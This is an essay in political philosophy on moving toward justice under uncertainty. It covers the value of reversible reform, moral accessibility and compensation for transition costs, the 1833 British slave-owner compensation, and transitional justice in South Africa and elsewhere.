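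The perfectly progressive society may be as unknowable as the ideal Barrett replaces with it, but he argues that reformers don't need to identify it. They can look for particular obstacles to improvement, such as the tendency of institutions to change in ways that favour the rich and powerful, and try to reduce them as they would try to solve any other immediate problem.

The proposal depends on people recognizing improvements. Barrett sets aside disagreement about what justice is in the article, but in the imaginary community of 100, the 60 people who want R and the 40 who reject it might disagree about whether the same experiment had succeeded. In his survey, he also warns that knowledge of how institutions work and the power to change them are dangerous when used for bad ends. A government that can correct mistakes quickly can usually also abolish good laws quickly.

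### How much reversibility is worth

A simple calculation shows how much it matters whether people can turn back. We score justice from 0 to 100 each year and add up the scores. Reform A scores 60 every year. Route B, which heads for the ideal, scores 40 a year for the first ten years. After that it either rises to 90 permanently, with probability p, or stays at 40 permanently.

Over 50 years, Reform A totals 3,000 points. Route B yields 400 points in its first ten years and then an expected 40 + 50p points a year for the remaining 40, so its expected total is 2,000 + 2,000p. This exceeds A's total only if p is greater than 0.5. Over 500 years, A totals 30,000 points and B's expected total is 20,000 + 24,500p, so B comes out ahead only if p is greater than about 0.41.

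A longer future helps Route B only a little, by making the ten bad years matter less. However long the future is, B is better than A only if p is at least 0.4, because below that B's average score after the first ten years is worse than A's.

Now suppose that if Route B fails, the society can abandon it and return to 60 points a year, 20 years after setting out. A failure then costs 20 points a year for 20 years, or 400 points in all. Over 500 years, a success is worth 14,500 points more than Reform A. Route B is now the better bet if p is above about 0.03. The smallest probability of success that would justify Route B in each case is:

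| | Over 50 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is permanent | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Society can return to 60 after 20 years | 0.29 | 0.03 |

If failure is permanent, making the future ten times longer lowers the threshold by only 0.09. Over 500 years, making failure reversible lowers it by 0.38. In this example, a long future mainly supports attempts that people can abandon, though people sometimes cite it to defend drastic and permanent change.

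The prediction objection is also stronger when failure is permanent. A reformer then needs to be about 40 or 50% confident that an untried route will work, and Gaus, Wiens and Barrett all give reasons to doubt that anyone could be. When failure is reversible and the future is long, a 3% chance of success is enough, and a sceptic about long-range prediction might easily accept that the chance is that high.

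But whether the society could turn back must also be predicted. After 20 years on Route B, some people will have jobs, land or power that depend on it and may block the return, and Reform A may no longer be available. If there is an even chance that the society could turn back after a failure, the 500-year threshold rises from 0.03 to about 0.26. Reformers who rely on being able to turn back therefore have a reason to secure a way back in advance, perhaps with an expiry date or a vote that the new officeholders cannot cancel.

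These totals also don't show who lives through the first ten years. A woman who is 75 when Route B begins may spend the rest of her life at 40 points, when she could have had 60. Nine tenths of the 500 years come after year 50, so most of the benefit goes to people not yet born. Adding the scores counts their gains as compensation for her loss, although she receives none of them.

### What a computed ideal would add

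A computed ideal would remove some of this uncertainty, because we would know that people would choose R after idealized reflection instead of having to guess. A procedure limited to societies people could reach would also avoid Wiens's argument, because it would search for the best of them directly.

A reformer who knew what people would choose after reflection still wouldn't know how they would react to a reform now. Barrett argues that even if we somehow knew which arrangement was ideal, we couldn't say with confidence which changes would bring us closer to it.

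Barrett says that ideal theory is impracticable specifically for agents like us. A machine that could work out humanity's reflective verdict might also be much better than we are at predicting backlash and lock-in. But these are different abilities, and evidence of one would not be enough to establish the other.

We assumed that the imaginary community's procedure was correct, but real people would also need a reason to trust it. They could test it on small questions, for instance by asking it what a group of citizens would conclude about a new bus system after studying it for a year, letting the citizens study it, and comparing the answers. A good record on a hundred such questions would be a reason to trust the procedure about the next bus system, but a weaker reason to trust it about R, since nobody has lived under R or completed the reflection that the procedure is supposed to predict.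 This is Gaus's error inflation again, because people can check the procedure only on cases close to the present.

A computed ideal could also change. Ten years into the transition, the community may have new technology and new experience of its own institutions, and running the procedure again might produce a result other than R. The designers could try to prevent this by having the procedure take future discoveries into account, but it would then have to predict them. Or they could rerun it every few years and treat each result as provisional. If the results changed a lot, Popper's objection would apply to them as it does to a philosopher's ideal.

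Suppose Route B leads to R. Before the report, people think there is a 50% chance that R is worth 90 points and a 30% chance that the route will get them there, so the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. If a true report makes them certain that R is worth 90 points, the probability doubles to 0.3. That is still too low to justify a 500-year route with no way back, but even 0.15 would have been enough if they could turn back after 20 years.

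## Moral accessibility and who bears the costs of the route

Suppose the community of 100 people knows that R is worth reaching and that the ten-year route leads there. Twenty people will still lose their homes or livelihoods on the way. Whether the community may take this route depends on how serious those losses are, whether it could avoid them, and who bears them.

### What moral accessibility adds to feasibility

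In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), Allen Buchanan says that a good ideal theory must be feasible, accessible and morally accessible. Lawford-Smith (2010) sets out Buchanan's definitions in *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*. An ideal is feasible if people could implement its principles given human psychology and abilities, the laws of nature and available resources. It is accessible if there is a "practicable route from where we are now" to something reasonably close to it. It is morally accessible if people could take that route without "unacceptable moral costs".

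In the country of large estates, equal family farms are feasible, since nothing in human nature prevents people from living that way. They are also accessible if the army is strong enough to seize the land. But if the owners would fight and several thousand people would die, the seizure doesn't make the farms morally accessible, although the thirty-year buy-out still might. An ideal is morally accessible if at least one acceptable route leads to it, so an objection to the seizure doesn't by itself rule out the farms.

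Even if the country divided the land without harming anyone, indebted families might sell their plots to a few rich neighbours within forty years. G. A. Cohen distinguished accessibility, or whether people can get to an arrangement, from stability, or whether they can stay there. Pablo Gilabert's *Justice and Feasibility* (2017) points out that problems of accessibility and stability can call for different remedies. A society that shared its goods according to need could discourage idlers with fines and a strong public spirit, but reformers who are still trying to create such a society have neither.

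An unstable ideal can be worth reaching if people benefit while it lasts. In *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, Guillery discusses a case, raised by Riz Mokal, in which a society can abolish slavery but slavery tends to come back. Justice would still seem to require abolition, and to require it again if slavery returned. However, a transition that imposes heavy burdens is harder to defend if the resulting arrangement will soon collapse.

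Moral accessibility can also change over time. The tenant who spent a winter in a car could have moved straight into a new flat if the builders had started on empty land. Gilabert argues that we have "dynamic duties" to change our circumstances so that we can achieve things we cannot achieve now. He is mainly thinking of political power, but the idea applies equally well to the hardship a route imposes. If every present route to an ideal is too harsh, the ideal's supporters can look for a way to make one less harsh.

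Whether the losses along a route are acceptable also depends on what would happen if nobody did anything. Suppose the community's present institutions drive five people out of their homes every year, and R would stop this. If the community stayed as it is for ten years, 50 people would lose their homes, whereas at most 20 would lose theirs on the route to R. That is a strong argument for taking the route, but not a conclusive one, because some of the 20 would probably have kept their homes if the community had stayed as it was.

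### A true ideal that nobody may pursue

If every route to an ideal really is unacceptable, we could conclude either that the ideal is false or that it is true but we may not pursue it.

Juha Räikkä came close to the former view in his 1998 article *The Feasibility Condition in Political Theory*. Philosophers commonly reject a political theory if what it recommends is infeasible. Räikkä proposed that judging whether an ideal is feasible should include judging "the necessary moral cost of changeover to the ideal". If people could reach an ideal only through a massacre, that would count against the theory that recommended it. As Lawford-Smith notes, he thought a theory could still meet the feasibility condition if the political will to carry it out was lacking.

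There is a good case for requiring that an ideal be reachable by morally acceptable means. A political theory is supposed to recommend institutions to people who start from existing conditions, and a recommendation they could follow only by doing something terrible is of little use to them. Guillery reports Räikkä's argument that a feasible proposal is one that people could implement successfully, and that a changeover with excessive moral costs is not a success. Calling an ideal true even though it fails this test may also be dangerous. Someone who believes that perfect justice can be reached only through a massacre will be constantly tempted to reconsider how bad the massacre would be.

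Several philosophers reply that Räikkä has merged two questions. Gilabert (2008), in *Global Justice and Poverty Relief in Nonideal Circumstances*, observes that a reform can succeed despite its moral costs. The reformers may not notice the costs or may carry on anyway, or a powerful few may force the reform on everyone else. A reform can become infeasible if people who believe it is wrong refuse to cooperate, but moral costs that nobody minds don't have this effect.

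Southwood adds in *The feasibility issue* that we drop infeasible options from our deliberations, whereas we may have to keep considering a very costly option because the alternatives are even worse. He also mentions unpublished work with Matthew Lindauer on how people use the word "feasible". People tend to resist calling a proposal feasible when it has serious costs, but this resistance can disappear once someone states the costs explicitly. That suggests cost is not part of what they mean by the word.

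Räikkä could give up the word "feasible" and still say that the harm done in reaching an ideal can make the ideal false. But then the owners of the estates could refute the case for equal farms by arming themselves. Suppose they buy rifles and swear to fight any reform, including the buy-out, so that equal farms can't be reached without a civil war. Their threat may be a decisive reason not to divide the land this year, but it is hard to see how it could show that the present distribution is fair.

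It seems better to say that the ideal is true but that people are not permitted to pursue it by any route now open to them. Gilabert's later essay provides terms for this by distinguishing evaluative judgements, about what we ought to bring about if we can, from prescriptive judgements, about what we ought to do given the obstacles we face. One of his examples is the view that nobody should be worse off through bad luck, including being born without marketable talents. To compensate people for this, officials would have to find out who lacked talent, perhaps by making them declare it, which would be humiliating. Fairness still counts in favour of the scheme, but respect for the people it is meant to help may be a sufficient reason not to carry it out. The encyclopedia entry *Feasibility and social justice* similarly argues that whether feasibility limits the requirements of justice depends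 on the kind of claim being made about justice.

An ideal that nobody may pursue can still affect what people do. Gilabert thinks it can help them rank the remaining options and prepare to act if circumstances change. If the best available arrangement leaves some people worse off for no good reason, the ideal should also lead those who are better off under it to show some humility. Räikkä's worry about usefulness therefore has less force than it seems to, although the temptation to excuse terrible means remains.

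Gilabert would decide whether to pursue a reform by judging both its result and the process that leads to it. He borrows Amartya Sen's distinction between a "culmination outcome", which is only the final state, and a "comprehensive outcome", which includes how people got there. Reformers could estimate each path's value and chance of success, then consider its moral costs and risks. But Gilabert wouldn't simply subtract every moral cost from a total. He says that taking one step backward to take two forward is sometimes unacceptable, because it sacrifices some people's rights for the benefit of others, or even for their own later benefit.

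A report that people would choose R after reflection is about what Sen calls a culmination outcome, the end state considered apart from how it is reached. They might prefer R to their present institutions but still prefer those institutions to ten years of upheaval followed by R.

### Which losses call for compensation

Buchanan's definition leaves open which moral costs are unacceptable. Some losses are much easier to justify than others, and some become much easier to justify if the people who suffer them are compensated.

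One of the landowners lives on rents from an estate that his grandfather took by force. The rents are an unjust advantage, and losing them is part of the ideal. The loss therefore isn't strictly a transition cost, and he has no claim to compensation for it. If the government paid him the estate's full value, he would have the same advantage in the form of money. He may still need housing and an income, and he should get the same help as anyone else who needs them.

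A retired clerk is in a different position. Five years ago she spent her savings of £50,000 on a small farm, which she lets to a tenant. The land registry confirmed her title, and she had no reason to doubt it. The reform disappoints what philosophers call a legitimate expectation, one that a person reasonably formed by relying on the established rules. The law may need to change, but the country as a whole made and enforced it, so it would be unfair for the entire cost of correcting it to fall on whoever held title when it changed. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that the state could take land when the public interest required it, but only if it paid the owners what the land was worth.

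Mill's rule is too generous to the grandson, who would receive the full value of stolen land, but something like it seems right for the clerk. She can reasonably ask for the money she spent in good faith, but not for all the rent she hoped to collect over the next thirty years. Her claim would be weaker if she had bought the farm after the government announced the reform. A promise to compensate everyone, whenever they bought, would encourage people to keep buying property that the government was about to abolish.

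Other people suffer ordinary hardship. The owner's driver loses his job, and a shop near the estate loses half its customers. Neither had a right to the owner's continued business, and if he had moved to the city by choice, nobody would have owed them anything. But here the whole country chose a policy it expects to benefit from, knowing that people like the driver would lose. It therefore has a reason to share their losses, as well as to relieve need. A year's wages and some training might be enough for the driver, since the aim is to help him find another job, not to guarantee him the old one for life.

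The most serious losses are violations of rights. Suppose officials throw a tenant out of her house without notice because they want to build a survey office there, and beat her when she objects. They owe her compensation, but paying it doesn't make the beating acceptable, even if they had set the money aside beforehand. Otherwise a rich enough government could do anything to people as long as it compensated them. Some acts may be wrong whatever they achieve, and compensation for those is only a partial remedy.

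Infringing a right is sometimes permissible. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Most people think the hiker acted permissibly but should still pay for the furniture. Similarly, if the survey really needed the tenant's land, and officials had given her notice, a hearing and another house, they might have acted rightly and still owe her compensation. So even reformers who are sure they did the right thing can't conclude from this that they owe nothing.

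These categories help to interpret "unacceptable moral costs". The owner's lost rents hardly count against the route. The clerk's and the driver's losses do count, but the government can compensate for most of them, so a route that would be unacceptable without compensation may be morally accessible if someone pays it.

### Who should pay

In the community of 100, suppose it would cost £30,000 to rehouse or retrain each of the 20 people who lose their homes or livelihoods, for a total of £600,000. Deciding that they should receive the money doesn't settle who should provide it. If nobody does, the 20 pay the whole cost of the transition themselves.

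There is a case for charging the people who committed the injustice, since they are responsible for the need to reform and making them pay might discourage others. But some will be dead, and others will have too little money or will have hidden it. Victims' claims against former rulers also raise difficulties that a tax cannot settle. Many people did nothing illegal under the old institutions, and some of them would have suffered for refusing to take part. The threat of a large bill may also make the people who run the old institutions fight harder to keep them, which could close off the only peaceful route.

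The community could instead charge those who benefit, either from the old injustice or from the reform. The landowner's grandson benefited from the old injustice. Although he didn't steal the estate, he has no good claim to keep what the theft produced, so it seems fair to charge him up to the amount of his remaining gain. The tenants will benefit from the reform, but charging them would make the victims of an injustice pay to end it. If the farming families pay 40% of the tax that funds the thirty-year buy-out, for example, they pay 40% of the price of land that should already have been theirs.

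Charging everyone equally is simple. Each of the 100 people would pay £6,000, including the 20 losers, who would get back only £24,000 of their £30,000. Supporters can say that the whole community maintained the old laws and will live under R. But some members had no vote or were the main victims of the old laws, and £6,000 might be a year's rent for one person and the price of a holiday for another.

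A charge based on ability to pay avoids this. Suppose the ten richest people hold half of the community's wealth. If everyone pays in proportion to wealth, those ten pay £30,000 each on average, and the other 90 pay an average of about £3,300. This raises all the money and takes the most from those who will miss it least. But the charge doesn't depend on what people did. A rich woman who spent her life opposing the old institutions may pay ten times as much as a poor man who made his living by enforcing them.

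These principles work better in combination. The community could first charge wrongdoers who can afford to pay, then recover gains that people still hold from the old injustice, and raise the rest in proportion to wealth. People whom the old institutions seriously wronged would pay nothing. This would assign costs by responsibility where it can be established, and still compensate losers when a wrongdoer has died penniless. People would dispute who belonged in which group, and if settling those disputes took years or cost more than it raised, a simple tax on wealth would be better.

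The community should compensate R's supporters and dissenters on the same terms. It would be unfair to pay supporters less for their losses because they got what they wanted. It would be worse to choose a route because its losses fell on the 15 people who will never accept R. Compensating the dissenters for their homes also wouldn't show that they had agreed to anything.

The timing of the payment matters as well as the amount. A family that receives £30,000 three years after losing its home has spent three years without one, and an elderly person might not live to receive the money. Where the community can foresee a loss, it should provide the new house or job before the loss occurs. No payment can make up for some losses, such as that of a neighbourhood where someone has lived for sixty years, and these are a reason to look for another route even if the community is willing to pay generously.

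### Costs that fall on earlier generations

When a transition lasts for decades, many of the people who make sacrifices for it die before it is finished. For example, the 75-year-old woman at the start of Route B gave up 20 points a year for a society she would never see.

Rawls discusses this problem in *A Theory of Justice* and cites two writers whom it troubled. The Russian writer Alexander Herzen saw a kind of chronological unfairness in human development, since people who live later profit from their predecessors' work without making the same sacrifices. Immanuel Kant had earlier found it disconcerting that earlier generations should carry their burdens only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last generation should have the good fortune to live in the finished building.

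Rawls thinks these feelings are natural but misplaced. Benefits pass only from earlier people to later ones. He says this is neither just nor unjust, because nobody can change it, but that institutions can respond to it justly or unjustly. He thinks the appropriate response is a just savings principle, which determines how much each generation should set aside for its successors. Savings include knowledge and institutions as well as factories and machinery.

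The people in the original position choose this principle without knowing which generation they belong to. In the revised edition, Rawls asks them to choose a rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. He expects them to require little of poor generations and more of rich ones. He admits he cannot say precisely what the rate should be, but he rejects adding up benefits over all generations, because that might demand heavy sacrifices from poor people for descendants who will be far better off.

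Route B looks bad by this standard. Its first ten years score 40 when they could have scored 60, so the people who live through them give up a third of what they could have had. If the route succeeds, they will also be the worst-off people on it. Someone who didn't know when they would be born might well prefer a slower route that scored 55 for forty years before rising to 90, even if its total over 500 years was a little lower. Rawls's principle doesn't prove that Route B is wrong, but it does imply that no total, however large, is enough to justify it.

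Rawls's reply to Herzen and Kant is less convincing. Nobody is to blame for time running in one direction, but a government that chooses between a harsh ten-year route and a mild forty-year one decides how much hardship each generation bears. People living through the harsh ten years can reasonably complain about that decision. The savings principle also doesn't specify who within a generation does the saving. A generation could satisfy it by taking the full amount from 20 people.

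People born later can also pay for part of a transition, because a government can borrow. The houses and the training have to come from the resources of people alive at the time, but taxpayers who later live under R, and benefit from it, can repay the lenders. If the community borrows the £600,000 at 3% interest and repays it over thirty years, each of its 100 members pays about £306 a year, and the 20 losers still receive their compensation at once.

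Borrowing has its own dangers, because future taxpayers have no vote on the loan but must repay it even if R turns out badly. Whether it is fair to charge them also depends on what the money was for and who received it.

### The price of British abolition

Britain borrowed for a transition of this kind when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 applied to about 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in the Caribbean, where it took effect on 1 August 1834. Parliament set aside £20 million for their owners and gave nothing to the people who had been enslaved. The £20 million was about 40% of the government's annual spending and averaged £25 for each enslaved person.

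Most of the enslaved people did not become free in 1834 either. Children under six did, but the others became "apprentices", who had to keep working for their former owners for up to 45 hours a week in return for food, clothing and lodging but no wages. Field workers were to remain apprentices until 1840 and everyone else until 1838. After protests by apprentices and a campaign in Britain, the Caribbean colonies released them all on 1 August 1838. By then a field worker could have done more than 9,000 hours of forced, unpaid labour since the law abolishing slavery took effect.

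The usual defence of these terms is that Parliament would not have passed the Act without them. Slave owners and their creditors had influential supporters in both houses, and many politicians who disliked slavery thought it wrong to take any legal property without payment. This defence is plausible and, if correct, is a strong argument for paying. Each year of delay would have kept about 800,000 people in slavery. It can be right to pay a kidnapper's ransom if that is the quickest safe way to free the victim.

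It is harder to show that abolition required these exact terms. In May 1833 the government had proposed to lend the owners £15 million and to keep field workers in apprenticeship for twelve years. The owners' representatives got the loan turned into a gift of £20 million, and the abolitionists got the twelve years reduced to six. Both sides won changes by pressing for them, so Parliament's acceptance of the final bargain doesn't show that it would have refused a better one. Antigua did without apprenticeship and freed everyone in 1834. This is some evidence that the other colonies could have done the same, although planters in Antigua owned nearly all the usable land and could expect freed people to keep working for them.

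Even if every part of the bargain was necessary, it was not therefore a fair way to share the burden. A family that pays a ransom doesn't concede that the kidnapper has earned it. The owners lost a gravely unjust advantage. Some were widows of modest means who lived in Britain on the income from a few enslaved people. They may have needed help, but need would have justified a small pension, not a payment based on the market value of human beings.

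Mill disagreed. He thought slavery had no place in any society that claimed to be just, but that once the state had expressly legalized it, abolishing it without fully compensating the owners would be another wrong. He praised the Act of 1833 for avoiding this. He argued from the owners' reliance on the law, which also supports the retired clerk's claim. But the clerk had no reason to think she was wronging anyone, while slave owners in 1833 had heard the case against slavery for half a century. And if Britain's responsibility for its slave laws meant that it owed something to the owners who had relied on them, it must have owed much more to the people those laws had forced to work without pay.

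By any of the principles for sharing costs, the burden fell on the wrong people. The slave owners who had done the wrong received money, and so did merchants and bankers who had profited by lending to them. British taxpayers provided the money. There was no income tax then, and the government relied heavily on duties on everyday goods, which took a larger share of a labourer's income than of a landowner's. The commissioners who handled the claims valued the enslaved people at about £45 million, so the £20 million in compensation covered less than half of the owners' claimed losses. The apprentices' unpaid labour made up part of the difference.

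Parliament could have paid the owners and still distributed the cost differently. It could have raised the £20 million from a tax on large properties, or recovered some of it later from the richest recipients. It could also have given the freed people land or money. Perhaps the owners would have blocked this in 1833, because they wanted workers who had no land. But by the end of 1838 the apprentices were free and Parliament no longer needed the owners' consent, so the need to buy votes cannot explain why it gave the freed people nothing after that.

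The government borrowed most of the £20 million, and the Treasury has said that taxpayers did not finish repaying the debt until 2015. Those taxpayers included descendants of the people who had received nothing.

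## Transitional justice after tyranny and civil war

In 1833 the British Parliament bought the slave owners' consent with money. Governments that replace a dictatorship or end a civil war often need the consent of soldiers and police, who usually want a promise that they won't be put on trial. Transitional justice refers to the trials, amnesties, truth commissions, reparations and reforms that societies use at such times. An amnesty protects people from punishment for past crimes. A truth commission is a temporary official body that investigates past abuses and usually publishes a report. In 2004 the United Nations defined transitional justice as everything a society does "to come to terms with a legacy of large-scale past abuses" (quoted in Wilton Park's *Transitional Justice in Contemporary Conflict Resolution*, 2026).

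Rawls asked which steps would bring a society closer to justice. Someone could answer that completely and still not know what to do about a policeman who tortured a student to death ten years ago. Two countries might be moving toward the same constitution, one after decades of torture and the other after decades of petty corruption. The first country would owe some of its citizens things that the second would not. A true report that people would choose R after reflection wouldn't be enough to work out what those things are, because it describes only the institutions people would want.

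The people involved in a transition also often disagree about its goal. When negotiations to end white rule in South Africa began in the early 1990s, the African National Congress (ANC), the largest opposition movement, wanted a single state governed by majority vote. The ruling National Party hoped for a constitution that would let minorities block decisions. The Inkatha Freedom Party, whose supporters were mainly Zulu, wanted strong regional governments, and some white Afrikaners wanted a country of their own.

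People who agree that past crimes should be addressed may still disagree about who should judge them. *New trends in transitional justice*, an article on Open Global Rights, describes a 2023 survey of more than 6,600 adults in Ethiopia, where a civil war had ended the year before. Over 90% said it would be unacceptable to have no trials, truth commissions, reparations or similar measures. Nationwide, 64% favoured trials in Ethiopian courts. In Tigray, the region at the centre of the war, only 2% did, and 87% wanted an international court or one with some foreign judges.

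### Murphy's theory

The philosopher Colleen Murphy's 2017 book *The Conceptual Foundations of Transitional Justice* offers a theory of what justice requires in these conditions. As Lenard explains in a review, the theory starts from four circumstances that Murphy thinks transitional societies share. First, their institutions systematically favour some groups over others, as apartheid did by denying black South Africans a vote in national elections and the right to live where they liked. Second, political wrongdoing is so common that people treat it as a fact of life. Third, the society's future is deeply unclear, as it was in South Africa between 1990 and the first democratic election in 1994, when about 14,000 South Africans died in political violence while the parties were still negotiating. Fourth, people are unsure whether the regime has any standing to make and enforce rules.

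Murphy argues that familiar kinds of justice don't fit these circumstances. Retributive justice punishes wrongdoers, and corrective justice makes them repair the damage they did. Both assume a fairly stable background. A burglar breaks rules that most people keep, and a court that convicts him upholds those rules. A security policeman who tortured detainees in Johannesburg in 1985 was doing roughly what his superiors expected of him, so imprisoning him would leave much of the wrong unaddressed.

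Murphy's alternative has two parts, which she compares to just war theory's requirements of a just cause and just conduct. A society must change how its members relate to one another, so that they share power on terms of respect and reciprocity. It must also treat victims and perpetrators fittingly along the way. A government could therefore build a working democracy and still fail by ignoring the people the old police tortured. Murphy thinks the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had little chance of achieving even accountability, although it convicted many of those who directed or carried out the violence. In her view, such trials can't properly express what is wrong with crimes that whole political groups committed together.

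Murphy also rejects the idea that transitional justice is a lesser version of ordinary justice, an approach that Ben Taleb (2019), in another review of her book, calls "principled compromise." Suppose a widow's country gives her husband's killer an amnesty, for good reasons. The compromise view implies that she has received less than justice, but on Murphy's view she may have received all that justice requires of a society in transition, provided that her country is really changing and has treated her fittingly in other ways.

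Lenard admires the theory but points out that the four circumstances don't include a wish to change, so a state that is simply falling apart could have all four. She also complains that the book ends with two failures, the Yugoslav tribunal and a half-hearted attempt at redress for women and girls abducted during the conflict in northern Uganda, and wonders whether any real country could meet the theory's standards. Murphy helps with this in a later paper by borrowing the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's distinction between a morality of duty, which sets a minimum, and a morality of aspiration, which describes excellence. With this distinction, we can say that a process fell short of the ideal without calling it unjust.

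### Whether transitions need their own kind of justice

Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Transitional Justice as Ordinary Justice*, deny that new democracies face a special moral problem. They were replying to theorists who thought trials and purges were illiberal and distracted new governments from more urgent work. They argue that established legal systems also go through political and economic shocks and use transitional measures to deal with them. For example, a parliament that bans a profitable industry has to decide what to do about people who entered it legally. Prosecutors regularly let one criminal go free to obtain evidence against another.

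The comparison with prosecutors is useful because South Africa offered amnesty in exchange for information. In both cases we can ask whether the public received enough in return and whether a less generous offer would have obtained it. But a prosecutor normally gives a getaway driver immunity to convict someone guilty of a worse crime. A South African officer could receive amnesty for a murder he had ordered, even if his confession led to no trial. The prosecutor also works for a state that controls its police, whereas South Africa's first democratic government inherited an army and a police force whose senior officers included possible defendants.

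The number of crimes matters too. Suppose a country has 200 ordinary murders a year and courts that can try 250. If a dictatorship leaves behind 20,000 political killings, the courts can try only 50 of them a year, and trying them all would take 400 years. Posner and Vermeule would call this only a difference of degree, but it is large enough that the courts could not follow the rule "try every murderer".

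None of this shows that transitions need new principles. Ohlin (2007), in *On the Very Idea of Transitional Justice*, describes one interpretation on which transitional justice is simply ordinary justice under altered material circumstances. That interpretation can accommodate overloaded courts and disloyal armies, and probably inequality too, since ordinary justice already condemns laws that deny people a vote because of their race. Murphy, in *Justice in Transitional Contexts*, relies mainly on the other two circumstances, uncertainty about the society's future and about who has authority. These change what a government can do, but it is less clear that they change what anyone deserves.

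The two views differ once the danger has passed. If the widow always had a claim to see her husband's killer tried, and only the threat of a coup prevented a trial, it is easy to explain why her country should do more for her when the threat disappears. Murphy could reply that a country which gave the killer an amnesty and did nothing more had never treated the widow fittingly. That reply is fair, but it brings her theory quite close to the ordinary one. Her most useful contribution may be the warning that a country can imprison every torturer and still be run for the benefit of the people who employed them.

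### South Africa's exchange of amnesty for truth

South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 ended with a passage requiring amnesty for crimes with political objectives. It left the details to the new parliament, which in 1995 passed the law that set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission under Archbishop Desmond Tutu. Members of the old security forces and of the movements that fought them could apply to the commission's amnesty committee. They had to disclose all the relevant facts about a crime and show that it had a political objective, but they did not have to apologize. Successful applicants could not be prosecuted or sued for damages, and victims could not sue the state for the crime. Anyone who didn't apply, or whose application failed, could still face trial.

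The political organization AZAPO and relatives of murdered activists challenged the law in *Azanian Peoples Organization (AZAPO) v. President of the Republic of South Africa* (1996). The relatives included Nontsikelelo Biko, whose husband Steve, a founder of the Black Consciousness movement, died of brain injuries in police custody in 1977. The challengers pointed out that the constitution gave everyone the right to have a court settle their legal disputes, and argued that international law obliged the state to punish grave war crimes.

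The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in July 1996. Ismail Mahomed, who wrote the main judgment, acknowledged that amnesty took away important rights. But the constitution had authorized the amnesty, so the right to go to court gave way to it. He explained why its drafters might reasonably have wanted this. The security forces had worked in secret, and most families had no evidence that would stand up in court. Without amnesty, the killers would have no reason to talk, and the families would have a right to a trial but no idea whom to accuse. Mahomed added that people who expected revenge under the new constitution might never have agreed to it.

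Mahomed gave a different reason for protecting the state from lawsuits. Money was short, and he argued that parliament was entitled to divide it between reparations and needs such as housing, schools and clinics. Without that protection, much of it might go to victims who happened to have enough evidence to win in court, while others who had suffered as much got nothing. He also doubted that the duty under international law to prosecute applied to a conflict inside one country, and noted that a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions encourages broad amnesties after civil wars. A writer in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, thought he had considered international law only in "a cursory fashion".

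Mahomed's two main arguments support different amnesties. An amnesty meant to stop officers from wrecking the transition had to cover those powerful enough to do so, whether or not they told the truth. One meant to obtain the truth should have gone only to people who had something to reveal. South Africa's law mixed the two, and the argument from truth doesn't fit every case. Another of the challengers, Mhleli Mxenge, was the brother of Griffiths Mxenge, a lawyer whom a police death squad murdered in 1981. The squad's commander, Dirk Coetzee, described the murder to a newspaper in 1989. A court convicted him and two others in May 1997, and the committee gave all three amnesty in August, before the court sentenced them. The family can't have learned much from their applications.

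The exchange also worked only when people feared a trial. Suppose an officer would receive 20 years if convicted. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of conviction, his expected sentence if he stays silent is ten years, and he may decide to confess. If he thinks the chance is 5%, his expected sentence is one year, and he may prefer that risk to public disgrace. In 1996 a court convicted Eugene de Kock, who had also commanded the death squad, and many of his former colleagues applied for amnesty. In the same year another court acquitted a former defence minister, Magnus Malan, over a massacre in 1987, and few soldiers applied.

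By November 2000 the committee had received 7,112 applications, granted 849 and refused 5,392. By the time it finished in 2001, it had granted roughly 1,170, or about one application in six. The rate was low largely because most of the people it refused were prisoners whose crimes had no political objective.

### A justification that victims could accept

In *The Moral Foundations of Truth Commissions* (2000), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson ask what would justify giving up prosecutions in order to have a truth commission. They assume that a country which does this sacrifices some justice. The commission's supporters therefore owe a moral justification to the people who bear the sacrifice.

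Gutmann and Thompson set three requirements for justifying a truth commission. The reasons for it must appeal to something comparable in moral importance to the justice that victims give up. Political stability isn't enough by itself, since a brutal dictatorship can be stable. The reasons must also be accessible to as many as possible of the people who want to live together on fair terms, including the victims. Finally, the commission should as far as possible put these reasons into practice in its own work, so that its justification doesn't depend entirely on good results that may not come.

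Gutmann and Thompson find the usual defences of truth commissions incomplete. Tutu often spoke of forgiveness, and of *ubuntu*, a southern African idea that people are fully human only through their relations with others. But some victims don't want to forgive, and a democratic government should not expect them to. An appeal to historical truth is more widely acceptable, although citizens may still disagree about what the truth means. Gutmann and Thompson prefer to justify a truth commission by the kind of politics it practises. If recent enemies describe what happened to them, answer one another in public and disagree with respect, they are already doing some of what a democracy requires.

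South Africa's commission did fairly well on this last point. It took statements from more than 21,000 victims and held many of its hearings in public, often in towns where no official had ever asked the victims what happened. It also criticized both sides. In 1998 the ANC, by then in government, went to court unsuccessfully to stop the commission from publishing its findings about the ANC's abuses.

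The requirement that victims could accept the reasons is harder to judge. A mother who doesn't know where the police buried her son can probably see why her country might offer the gravedigger amnesty, even if she would rather see him tried. Griffiths Mxenge's family had less reason to accept the exchange, because they already knew who had killed him. The argument from peace does apply to them, but accepting it means giving up a trial because some of the people who deserve one are dangerous. It seems possible to accept that reason and still resent it. Gutmann and Thompson don't require every victim to agree, and the challengers in the AZAPO case clearly didn't agree. Under Gutmann and Thompson's standard, the commission could be justified despite these objections, but its supporters would still have to answer them.

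### What happened in other countries

South Africa's negotiators feared that trials would provoke the army and police. Political scientists have studied whether such fears are generally correct, and their results have changed considerably as the data have improved.

Olsen, Payne and Reiter found in *The Justice Balance* (2010) that trials combined with amnesties improved democracy and human rights, with or without a truth commission. Their study, also described in *Does Transitional Justice Work?* (2009), compared 91 transitions from authoritarian rule between 1970 and 2004, using published ratings of political freedom and state violence. Neither trials nor amnesties had a clear effect alone, and truth commissions alone were associated with worse ratings. They suggest that trials hold some people to account, while amnesties reassure those who might otherwise attack the new democracy. When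 the old rulers are still strong, a country can grant amnesty first and begin trials years later.

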